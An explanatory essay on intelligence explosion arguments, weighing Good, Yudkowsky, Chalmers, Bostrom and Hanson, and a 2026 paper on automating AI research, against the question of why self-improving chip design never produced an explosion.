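# Why intelligence explosion arguments treat self-improving AI as unlike other technology

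## What an intelligence explosion argument claims

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. The British statistician Irving John Good (1965) named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. For decades it interested mainly philosophers, futurists and a few AI researchers. By 2026 the companies that build the leading systems were treating it as a practical matter, because those systems had started to do much of the companies' own work. In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, according to the AI developer's *When AI builds itself*.

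Anyone who argues that an explosion will follow has to explain why computer chips have not had one. Engineers design chips on computers made of earlier chips. *When Machines Improve Machines* (Vinding, 2020) quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam's 2010 description of this loop at the chipmaker Intel. Faster chips give Intel more powerful design computers, which run more sophisticated simulations and take more of the work off the hundreds of people who work on each chip, and this leads to faster chips. Yet Intel did not pull far ahead of the rest of the economy, and Naam observed that its growth had slowed as it got larger. Few people have forecast a "chip explosion", and those who include chips in an explosion generally assume that AI will design them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, for instance, describes a loop in which AI takes over the design work of firms such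 as Nvidia and TSMC. The question is therefore what AI would add to a loop that has existed for decades without exploding.

### Good's argument

Good's argument takes only a few lines, and it runs as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
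4. There would "then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

The last step of Good's argument holds only if the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Later writers often leave out this condition, though *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) keeps it. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

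The opening steps are hard to dispute. If people have built the best machine they can, and that machine is better than people at building machines, it should be able to build one better than itself. Good supports the rest of the argument only with the word "unquestionably". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good leaves implicit the repetition in which one system builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. But repetition alone does not produce an explosion. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability. It builds one that scores 110, which builds one that scores 115, which builds one that scores 117.5, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine in the series designs a better machine, as Good said, but none of them ever reaches 120. The argument also does not address how long each step takes. Even gains that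 stay large will add up slowly if each new design takes ten times as long as the one before.

The computer scientist Ed Felten pressed this objection in 2018 on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, using the example of computer chess. Over more than thirty years, computing power grew exponentially and chess algorithms improved at a similar pace, but playing strength rose roughly linearly on the standard Elo scale. Felten argued that if designing machines is like playing chess, machine intelligence would also grow barely faster than linearly. He found this very plausible but admitted that nobody can know for sure. The example is weaker than it looks, because each gain of a given number of Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds, and whether progress looks explosive depends partly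 on the scale used to measure it. The example still shows that the inference needs a premise about how hard each further improvement is, which Good did not supply.

Many people who take the idea seriously today claim less than Good did. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research *could* lead to an intelligence explosion.

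### Loops, returns and kinds of growth

A feedback loop is a process whose output becomes one of its own later inputs. In a savings account, for example, the interest joins the balance and earns interest itself. Felten's example account pays 1 percent a year, so its balance grows exponentially, meaning by the same percentage every year, and doubles in about seventy years. Nobody would call that a wealth explosion. Even fast exponential growth may not count as an explosion. Felten put the growth of computing power at 60 percent a year, or some ten-billion-fold over several decades, and judged that it had been a big deal but had not changed the basic nature of human life.

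Loops can also be too weak to matter. Steve Newman, in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, imagines a manufacturer that spends $10 million a year making widgets and puts $5 million into research on a better process. The new process is 3 percent more efficient, which saves $300,000 a year. The savings can fund more research, which creates a loop, but the company needs more than sixteen years to recover the $5 million. Most loops weaken further through diminishing returns, because people find the easy improvements first and each new one takes more effort than the last. Newman gives chips as an example, since keeping up their rate of improvement has taken drastically more research spending over time.

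The interesting cases are super-exponential, meaning the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. Ord distinguishes this from a stricter kind, singular growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date in the mathematical model. The difference is easiest to see in how long each successive doubling takes.

| Kind of growth | Months per doubling | Doublings complete after 2 years | Doublings complete after 10 years |
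|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line | 12, 24, 48, 96 … | 1 | 3 |
| Exponential | 12, 12, 12, 12 … | 2 | 10 |
| Super-exponential, not singular | 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 … | 3 | about 12,000 |
| Singular | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 … | infinitely many | the model has already broken down |

The waits in the last row add up to exactly 24 months, however many there are. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Modellers expect some limit to intervene first, and they use such curves to describe the growth before then. Some writers, including Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, still reserve the phrase "intelligence explosion" for growth that would become infinite in a finite time. Most use it more loosely, for any rapid rise that feeds itself.

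Self-sustaining acceleration is the more useful term from Cunningham and colleagues for the puzzle about chips. It means that the growth rate keeps rising even though outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power, stay fixed. AI companies have not held those inputs fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total staff at the leading labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. We can't tell from fast progress under those conditions what the loop could do on its own.

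### Automation, acceleration and unpredictability

Intelligence explosion arguments tend to make three claims without distinguishing them: that AI will automate AI research, that progress will then accelerate by itself, and that nobody will be able to foresee the result. Good already made all three when he expected machines to design every later machine and asked "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

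A lab could automate all of its AI research and still see progress slow down. In an imaginary lab, 100 researchers take a year to double the efficiency of the lab's AI, so that the same chips can do twice as much work. AI then takes over all of the research, at the same quality and cost as the people it replaces. Because of the doubling, the lab now has the equivalent of 200 researchers. But if the easy ideas have gone and each doubling needs three times as much work as the one before, the next doubling takes 18 months and the one after that takes 27.

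If each doubling needs exactly twice as much work as the last, the larger workforce and the harder problems cancel out, and the lab doubles its efficiency once a year indefinitely. *The Curve of Capability*, a 2010 essay on the forum LessWrong, describes chip design as roughly like this, because each generation of computers helps design the next, but each new design needs twice the computing power to finish in the same time.

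If each doubling needs only one and a half times as much work as the last, the waits shrink from 12 months to 9, then to just under 7, then to about 5. This acceleration is self-sustaining, but anyone who knew the figure of one and a half could work out in advance when the lab would reach each doubling, at least until the model breaks down four years in. An argument that the process is unpredictable therefore needs a further reason, perhaps that nobody knows the figure, or that minds far beyond the human will do things people cannot anticipate, which was Vinge's concern.

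Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic keep the claim that AI will speed up its own development fairly separate from the claim that it will automate that development completely. In the scenario they think most likely, AI does most of the development work while people still choose the research directions and judge the results. Gains still compound, to the point where an organisation of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or more. In a further scenario, AI systems build their own successors, and the supply of computing power determines how fast they progress. Favaro and Clark admit that they "do not have good intuitions" for what that world would look like. Even then, they argue, much of ordinary life would continue at its old pace, since more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward.

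It also matters which capabilities are accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. AI might improve quickly at work where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as making training code run faster, and much less at everything else. People outside the labs might then notice little of the acceleration happening inside them.

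### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Much of the current debate uses another phrase, "recursive self-improvement", but people disagree about what it means. One definition is a technology that contributes to its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues remark that this could cover almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. It certainly covers chips. AI does improve itself recursively under that definition, but this gives no reason to expect anything unusual.

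METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, traced some of the confusion over the phrase in a July research note. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, among others, use it for any feedback from AI capability to AI improvement. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, gives a much stricter definition in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. The loop must be closed, each model must yield bigger improvements than the last, and no friction may build up. Lambert expects friction to build up, and so predicts progress closer to linear than exponential. Anthropic uses the phrase for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor entirely by itself, and wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet".

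In the same month, OpenAI said that it saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in existing systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI* in the newsletter The Batch. The two companies may have agreed on the facts but used the term differently. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that Clark soon distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which AI designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which the labs' productivity begins to compound.

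The word "self" is also ambiguous. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, a forum post, distinguishes AI researchers that replace human ones and build a different, better AI from a single AI that redesigns itself while keeping its memories and goals. Ord counts both. His definition covers everything from AI that gives human researchers a little help to AI that does all the work, and it includes loops whose gains quickly fizzle out. By that definition, recursive self-improvement goes back at least to 2016, when researchers used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks. The broad definition is safer to use because it leaves open whether any acceleration follows, while the stricter ones assume part of the answer.

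### Four answers to the chip puzzle

Writers explain the difference between AI and chips, or deny that there is one, in four main ways. Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Sustained Strong Recursion* that AI is different because the inventor improves along with the invention, as if Intel's engineers ran on their own chips instead of merely using them. Naam and Vinding reply that every technology helps to build its successor, and that AI will run into outside limits as the others did. A number of economists think the answer depends on how much extra progress extra research produces, which can be measured and could make AI either like or unlike other technologies. Felten and other critics say that proponents have asserted an explosion more than argued for it, and they place the burden of proof on those who predict one.

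## The case that AI differs because the inventor is improved too

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, worked out the strongest claim that AI is an exception. He started from the fact that the human brain has barely changed since people began to farm. An engineer who designs a bridge today can use Newton's theory of gravity, the experimental method and a computer, none of which the first farmers had, but the engineer's brain has the same parts as theirs.

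### Better tools, the same brain

Yudkowsky distinguished the object level (the things that get better) from the meta level (the process that improves them). In biology, cats and butterflies are at the object level and natural selection is at the meta level. Animals have changed enormously, but the process of mutation and selection has changed only rarely, as when sexual reproduction arose. In human history, tools and theories are at the object level and the brain is at the meta level. Each invention makes more inventions possible, so progress can speed up, but people have not yet used any invention to redesign the brain.

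Writing and science complicate this argument because they do change how people think. Yudkowsky granted that they were powerful enough to shape history, but thought their effect on the brain was shallow. He suggested that telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment would not help them, because the advice is useful only to a brain that can already do most of the thinking required.

With AI the two levels could merge. Suppose someone gives an AI the seemingly ordinary programming task of writing a better method for storing and recalling memories. If the AI's own memory runs on the old method, it can install the new one and then do every later task with a better memory, including the task of improving itself again. Intel's engineers get faster computers from their work, but their own memories don't improve. Yudkowsky made much the same point about the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart,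 saying that the mouse he invented did not make him much smarter.

The argument starts from the observation that brains stayed much the same while technology advanced. The boundaries between its levels are a matter of definition, and Yudkowsky called his own partly arbitrary. The claim that merging the levels would make progress much faster is a conjecture, and he knew of two kinds of program that had merged them to some degree without speeding up progress in that way.

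One self-improving program was the optimising compiler, which rewrites programs so that they run faster and can do the same to its own code. If it makes itself 20 percent faster, it can search for more shortcuts in the same time, which might bring the total gain to 24 percent, then 24.8 percent, but never more than 25. The other was EURISKO, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote around the start of the 1980s. It worked by rules of thumb and had rules for changing its rules, including the ones that made the changes. EURISKO became champion of a war game called Traveller without ever having played a human before. Then its changes to itself led to fewer and fewer further improvements, and Lenat could not push it any further.

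So a program can improve its own ability to invent and still stop improving. Yudkowsky's explanation was that EURISKO lacked insight, because it changed its rules either blindly or by simple recipes, whereas a human programmer would have understood the purpose of each change. That is plausible, but he proposed it after the fact, and it gives no way to tell in advance how much insight a program needs to keep improving.

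He still expected a self-improving AI either to stall, as EURISKO did, or to take off within weeks or hours. He thought only a very particular law of diminishing returns would produce anything in between. This is the weakest step in the argument because it assumes that nothing outside the loop slows the process down. A fixed supply of computing power, for example, could hold growth to a moderate pace under many different laws of returns.

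Yudkowsky's evidence against a stall came from human evolution. Natural selection worked on our ancestors with roughly constant pressure, and it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had for the previous step. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. He concluded that better brains did not get drastically harder to find, at least up to the human level. This is evidence against the idea that each gain in intelligence takes ten times as much work as the last. But it comes from a blind search that stopped at human intelligence, which is about where an intelligence explosion would have to begin. It may also mislead, since only a species for which the search went well could look back and judge it easy. Yudkowsky himself described this as reasoning by analogy.

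### The return on reinvested thought

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked what return an AI gets from investing its thinking in more computing power, faster hardware or better algorithms. All of these let it think more or better, so the return is the extra thinking it gains for the thinking it put in.

Yudkowsky explained the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led to an average of k new neutrons, so the reaction would die away if k was below 1 and grow if it was above 1. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the neutrons doubled every two minutes. They would have doubled every tenth of a second if all of them had been released immediately, but 0.6 percent appeared only after a delay. The same return, in this case k, can therefore produce growth more than a thousand times as fast,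 depending on the generation time, which is how long each cycle takes. Yudkowsky used the example to introduce these terms, not to claim that AI resembles uranium, and then described what three different returns would look like for AI.

With k below 1, self-improvement fizzles. Suppose returns are logarithmic, so that a million units of thinking improve the AI by only six units. Reinvesting those six raises the total from 1,000,000 units to 1,000,006, which barely increases the gain. In this world, engineers might build millions of copies of a mind as good as the mathematician John von Neumann's and find that together they accomplished little more than one would.

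With k slightly above 1, AI joins the world economy gradually and growth speeds up. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the economy would double in between a month and a year. Even this middle case would be far outside historical experience, though Yudkowsky thought it would leave people some chance to react.

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to lead, on average, to well over one further improvement, and to do so quickly. To argue that AI could meet these conditions, Yudkowsky returned to the fact that human brains have stayed the same. People have built on their gains in farming, science and computers, but have never been able to use them to get bigger brains, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. An AI could make all of these improvements to itself, so he argued that its growth should be sharply faster than ours.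 He added that an AI, unlike a pile of uranium, would look for ways around whatever held it back.

The first half of that is observation, but being able to invest in something does not guarantee a good return. If better mental algorithms are extremely hard to find, an AI gains little from searching for them. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had a strong grasp of how hard it is to improve a general AI, and presented the size of the return as an open problem.

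### Chalmers's premises

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument from three premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse.

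1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to continue.

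Chalmers supported each premise with a smaller argument, and the steps in these differ a good deal in kind.

| Step | Kind of claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| People can build human-level AI | Conjecture resting on observation | Evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, and the brain appears to be a machine that people could one day simulate |
| The method that produces it will be easy to improve | Conjecture | Almost every program so far has been improvable |
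| Improving such a method yields AI+ | Definition | This is what Chalmers means by an "extendible" method |
| A more intelligent machine can design a correspondingly more intelligent one | Conjecture | The proportionality thesis |
| Enough such steps lead to AI++ | Arithmetic | Holds if each step multiplies intelligence by at least some fixed factor |

The second step is less trivial than it looks. Sexual reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence, but nobody can refine the process to produce geniuses. Simulating a human brain has the same drawback, since a more exact simulation is just more like the original person. Chalmers thought machine learning would be easy to extend, because people can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

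The argument depends mostly on the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine can design one that is 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the 49th generation will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the first designer. That takes about half a century at one generation a year, or about four years at one a month. If the gain instead keeps halving, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, as Chalmers allowed it might, intelligence levels off far below that.

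He believed the thesis mainly because small differences between designers seem to make large differences to their designs. Alan Turing's brain was not so different from an average one, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person does not. But this comparison mostly shows that some problems require a threshold level of ability, which Turing had and most people lack. We can't infer from it what a mind 10 percent better than Turing's would have achieved, or whether its successor would have gained another 10 percent.

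The journal later published 26 commentaries on the article. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers called proportionality the key issue, said he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on it, and admitted that he had no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible. He also repeated a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we have taught to be better at teaching than any existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow.

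Nobody expects a teaching explosion, although the parody has the same form as Good's argument. Chalmers pointed out that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better, and that the pupils' brain capacity would eventually limit the gains. The second reason reflects Yudkowsky's distinction, because each generation of teachers passes on better methods to brains of the same design, while each generation of AI could have a better design. AI might therefore escape the limit that stops teaching. This does not show that an AI that is 10 percent better would build a successor that is 10 percent better, since there may be other limits.

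Anyone who doubts that intelligence is a single measurable thing can still apply the argument to a narrower ability, such as programming, as Chalmers suggested. If better programmers can write programs that program better still, programming ability will explode. Other abilities will then follow to the extent that they depend on programming ability or that better programmers can build systems that have them. This seems likely enough for science, but Chalmers thought it less plausible for happiness.

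Chalmers concluded that there was a prima facie case for an explosion absent defeaters, and he thought the most likely defeater was that people or machines would choose not to continue. This condition makes his conclusion weaker than it sounds, because defeaters include shortages of resources. An explosion that stalled for lack of chips would still be consistent with his argument.

### Bostrom's ratio

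In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom summed up the problem in a single ratio:

rate of increase in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. People supply the effort at first, but as the system gets better it supplies more of it, until it contributes more than everyone else. Yudkowsky's merged levels concern optimisation power, the numerator in the ratio of the two, because the system that people are improving starts to improve itself.

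The ratio is close to a definition. If recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit of improvement, then effort divided by recalcitrance equals the rate of improvement, for chips or bridges as much as for AI. The ratio is useful because it shows how much depends on recalcitrance. Suppose the system does all the work, so that effort is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows linearly, even though the machine is designing itself. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster than exponential.

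Bostrom thought recalcitrance could be low around the human level. For example, a system might be held back for years by one missing insight, and finding it could take the system from well below human ability to well above it. This is possible, but it was conjecture in 2014, because there was no human-level AI whose recalcitrance anyone could measure. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) calls the growth assumptions behind such arguments scientifically implausible and finds that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom overcomes the case for scepticism.

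### Copying, speed and shared learning

Other arguments for treating AI as an exception do not require a machine cleverer than any human. In a 2012 survey, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon listed advantages that a mind would have simply because it is software. Each human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate. Once an AI can do the same work, its owner can run another copy for the price of the computing power. If one copy learns a skill, the others can have it too.

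Copying an AI that can do research adds a researcher, whereas factories copy chips in enormous numbers without adding any chip designers.

Speed would have a similar effect. An AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person does a year of thinking in less than four days. In his reply, Chalmers imagined a being that achieved in one second what hundreds of scientists on the Manhattan Project took years to do. He thought it would be many levels beyond us even if it were no cleverer than those scientists.

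The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff argued in 1985 that speed alone could produce an explosion. Suppose designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. Chalmers noted that a speed explosion is logically independent of an intelligence explosion, and that the limits of physics would eventually stop the speedup. A more immediate difficulty is that faster thinking shortens only the thinking part of the work, and building the factory for each new chip still takes years.

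Software can already be copied, and copies can already share quickly what one of them learns, but how much these advantages would speed up research is conjecture. A thousand copies of the same mind may have the same ideas, and some problems have to be solved in order. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, found that how quickly a digital mind could exploit such advantages depends heavily on how hardware grows and how easy it is to modify minds. Copying and speed alone would also give only a one-time jump in the pace of research. A lab that went from a thousand researchers to a million would move faster, but its progress would not keep accelerating unless the research made the workforce larger or better again.

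### The warning of September 2026

That last condition is central to the most prominent recent statement of the case, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which 22 researchers published in September. They include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, as well as Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer at Microsoft, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The paper describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research, and this workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it further. It concentrates on improvements in software because a lab can put a better AI system to work almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

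They also address the chip puzzle, and their answer is more modest than Yudkowsky's. They accept that past technologies had feedback loops, as in chip design, but write that AI may differ in how much of the work of producing the next generation it would do. An AI could do that work by doing the job of the people who now train new models, without having to understand its own code or redesign itself while it runs.

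How much a faster AI speeds up a project depends heavily on the share of the work it does. Suppose an AI works ten times as fast as people, and each task has to wait for the one before. If the AI does 30 percent of the work, the whole project goes about 1.4 times as fast as it would with people alone. Doubling the AI's speed then makes the project only 2 percent faster, because people still do the rest at their old pace. The same doubling makes the project about 31 percent faster if the AI does 90 percent of the work, and twice as fast if it does all of it. A design tool that helps with a small part of the work can therefore keep improving for decades without starting an explosion. On this view, AI and chips differ in degree, but the effect of an improvement grows very steeply as the last human tasks disappear.

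Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, which Chan and colleagues say could be about ten times too high or too low. Both inputs are estimates from real systems, but it is a conjecture that AI as good as a top researcher will need about as much computing power to run as today's models do.

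To gauge how much difference so many researchers would make, the paper considers the reverse, and says that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. That is reasonable, but it doesn't follow that ten times as many would speed up progress to the same extent. The paper itself lists duplicated effort and the difficulty of dividing up research among the things that could hold progress back.

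By one estimate, AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. The calculation assumes that the first doubling of software efficiency takes four and a half months, about the recent rate, and that each later doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. Nine doublings then take about 17 months, after which a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The 76 percent comes from historical estimates of the return to research, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Progress accelerates only if the return is above 1. The central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the three the range of uncertainty extends well below 1. The calculation also doesn't account for shortages of computing power or data.

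They are most confident about automation, writing that AI is on track to do most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years. They think diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, although the data are limited, and they call the evidence on computing power mixed. Their evidence about tasks that prove hard to automate is only indirect, and they have no direct evidence about slow steps such as training runs, which can last three months or more. They do not estimate the probability of an explosion, but conclude that a "coherent pathway" to one is consistent with the evidence so far.

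Some news coverage stated the claim more strongly than the paper did. In the Axios article *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) reports the researchers as saying that AI that automates its own improvement *will* create an explosion, whereas the paper says that it could. The article later adds that they consider the outcome far from certain.

Chan and colleagues argue that the stakes justify preparing before anyone has settled the question. One of their main requests is that governments consider requiring AI companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their systems are improving and what is slowing that improvement. They want this because much of the data that would show whether the loop is starting exists only inside those companies.

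## The case that every technology helps to build its successor

People who deny that AI is an exception point out that self-improvement is common in technology. Smiths use hammers to forge new hammers, and programmers use existing programming tools to write new ones. On this view, AI is one of many technologies that have helped to build their successors, and it will behave much as the others did.

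It is much easier to show that such feedback loops are common than to show that AI's will be no stronger than the others, and the first claim does not imply the second. Every disease that passes from person to person also spreads through a feedback loop, and most outbreaks die out. That is some reason to expect the next outbreak to die out, but we would still need to find out how contagious the new disease is.

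### Engelbart's tools

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of blog posts mostly from late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson looked for a real test case. Hanson says one type of tool aids another if people use it to improve the other. Tools can form a circle, as when A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. If the circle is short and the help is strong, all the tools in it may improve very quickly for a while. But such bursts usually run out, and by Hanson's count no more than three in human history have had a large and lasting effect on the world economy's growth rate.

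Hanson then imagined a company called UberTool, which finds a promising circle of tools and keeps the main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it.

In 1962 Engelbart proposed a set of computer tools to help people think, including the people building the tools. His team built many of them, and in 1968 it showed the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. It never gained a large lead over others, though similar tools later spread through the whole economy. Hanson saw no sign that the tools had made the team's members radically more productive, even at improving the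 tools.

Hanson did not think that Engelbart had missed a key idea. He suspected that even if Engelbart had traveled forward in time and seen modern software, it would not have made much difference, because useful tools also require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

One failed project is weak evidence, since projects fail for many reasons. A reader of Overcoming Bias, the blog where Hanson posted the example, noted that Engelbart's team had expected people to give up the standard keyboard for a one-handed one, and suspected that the group lacked business sense. The team also lost its funding, so its work doesn't show how far its self-improvement loop would have gone.

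Another reader of Overcoming Bias objected that Engelbart's plan had pretty much succeeded. The reader pointed out that nobody could place two billion transistors on a new chip without using current chips, and that the internet connects the people who do the work. This is good evidence that computing improves itself. It also shows that a loop of self-improvement can transform the world without giving any one team a decisive lead.

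### More output or more invention

Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was measuring the wrong thing. A tool can greatly increase what people produce while barely increasing the rate at which they invent better tools, and only the second effect contributes to recursive improvement. Engelbart was right to be enthusiastic about cutting and pasting text, but if he overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort goes into struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20 percent shrinks to 2 percent. The rest of the effort goes into thinking of good sentences and arguments, which the computer can't help with.

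Engelbart's team also depended on chips, electricity and ideas from outside, and could not improve any of these by working faster. If a team creates 1 percent of the progress it relies on, a 50 percent gain in its productivity speeds up that progress by only half a percent. Yudkowsky thought this would change if the tool were itself a mind and could take over more and more of the intellectual work that outsiders had been doing.

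Hanson found it hard to believe that Yudkowsky really thought office workers with modern computers were only 10 percent more productive than those of 1950, even at creating better computer tools. He also asked why only changes to the mind should count as recursive. Many important innovations have let people change something they previously had to accept as given. Each one has created more ways to improve everything else, yet the growth rate has very rarely changed.

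Yudkowsky answered that office work was not the kind of productivity that mattered. He doubted that computer science would be very far behind if nobody had invented the mouse, but admitted he did not know. Neither man had measured how much Engelbart's tools sped up the making of new tools, and the percentages in their exchange are guesses or illustrations. If Yudkowsky's are roughly right, we can learn from the case that a loop stays weak while people do nearly all of the inventing, but we can learn little about an AI that does most of the inventing itself.

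### Many small innovations in many firms

Hanson's broader argument was about where progress comes from. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) includes a passage from one of his books that describes a scenario he found implausible. In this scenario, a small team with a single AI system starts with resources that are tiny on a global scale, then finds one big innovation in AI software design that lets the team and its AI improve very quickly.

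Hanson thought innovation rarely works like that. In the 2008 debate he said the best competitor's lead over the rest tends to be larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if each win makes the next one easier, and smaller if firms need one another's products, follow shared standards or can see what their rivals are doing. The first form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated every competitor, but the pioneers of farming and industry did not. Hanson attributed this mainly to information leaking out more easily.

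Intelligence may also consist of many small parts. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson considers the claim that AI researchers could already reproduce an insect's core functions. He thinks that much of an insect's intelligence lies in doing many small things reliably in complicated surroundings. If human intelligence is similar, a lab would need many separate improvements to surpass it, and no single discovery would put the lab far ahead.

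Yudkowsky expected AI projects to share much less than other industries do. In 2008 nobody could buy ready-made knowledge and plug it into a new AI system. He pointed out that even two AIs with the same code might form different internal concepts of the same apple, and would struggle to exchange what they had learned. This part of his case is much weaker now, because developers routinely download other people's trained models and adapt them.

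Even if Hanson is right about all of this, AI's loop could still be strong. In a later summary quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he himself says that if past trends continue, the world economy will likely go through a transition within the next few centuries. The transition would last about a decade, and afterwards the economy might double every few months or faster, instead of every fifteen years. An economy that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year. Hanson attributes the steady growth of recent times to the typically tiny size of a single innovation compared with the world economy. This gives reason to doubt that one small team will leave everyone else behind, but the economy as a whole could still accelerate enormously.

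The argument also applies less well to a large AI company than to a small team. A company that ran the millions of AI researchers in the estimate by Chan and colleagues might produce thousands of small insights on its own. It is less clear whether the company could replace Hanson's community, since builders learn a lot from the people who use their tools. The company would still get its chips from other firms.

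### How far past cases can guide a forecast

The dispute over Engelbart reflected a disagreement about method. Yudkowsky was astonished that anyone would compare the mouse to a self-improving AI. Hanson answered that every comparison ignores some details and keeps others. A hammer's colour, for example, matters when choosing one to decorate a wall, but not when working out how much it adds to the weight of a toolkit. For predicting growth, he preferred concepts that thousands of economists had tested over decades on things that actually grew. He warned that inventing a new theory about the distant future is far too easy, so a theory should first prove useful on something closer to hand.

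Relying only on tested ideas is sensible, but it can fail when something new comes along. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have predicted the effects of human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that an observer at the time might not have had enough evidence to predict them well.

A second objection is more damaging because it applies even when there is plenty of data. Moore's law, for example, is the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and Yudkowsky listed several explanations that fit the record equally well. Progress might depend on elapsed time alone. It might instead depend on investment, which has been growing exponentially, or on how much thinking researchers do, and they have always thought at about the same speed. These explanations lead to very different forecasts if the researchers become programs running on the chips.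 Each generation of chips could then arrive sooner than the last if progress depends on thinking, whereas the pace would stay the same if it depends only on time.

No earlier technology took over the inventors' thinking, so none of the historical cases in this debate can show what happens when one does. That weakens the inference from Engelbart to AI, but it doesn't support Yudkowsky's forecast either, because these cases also can't show whether the loop would then be strong.

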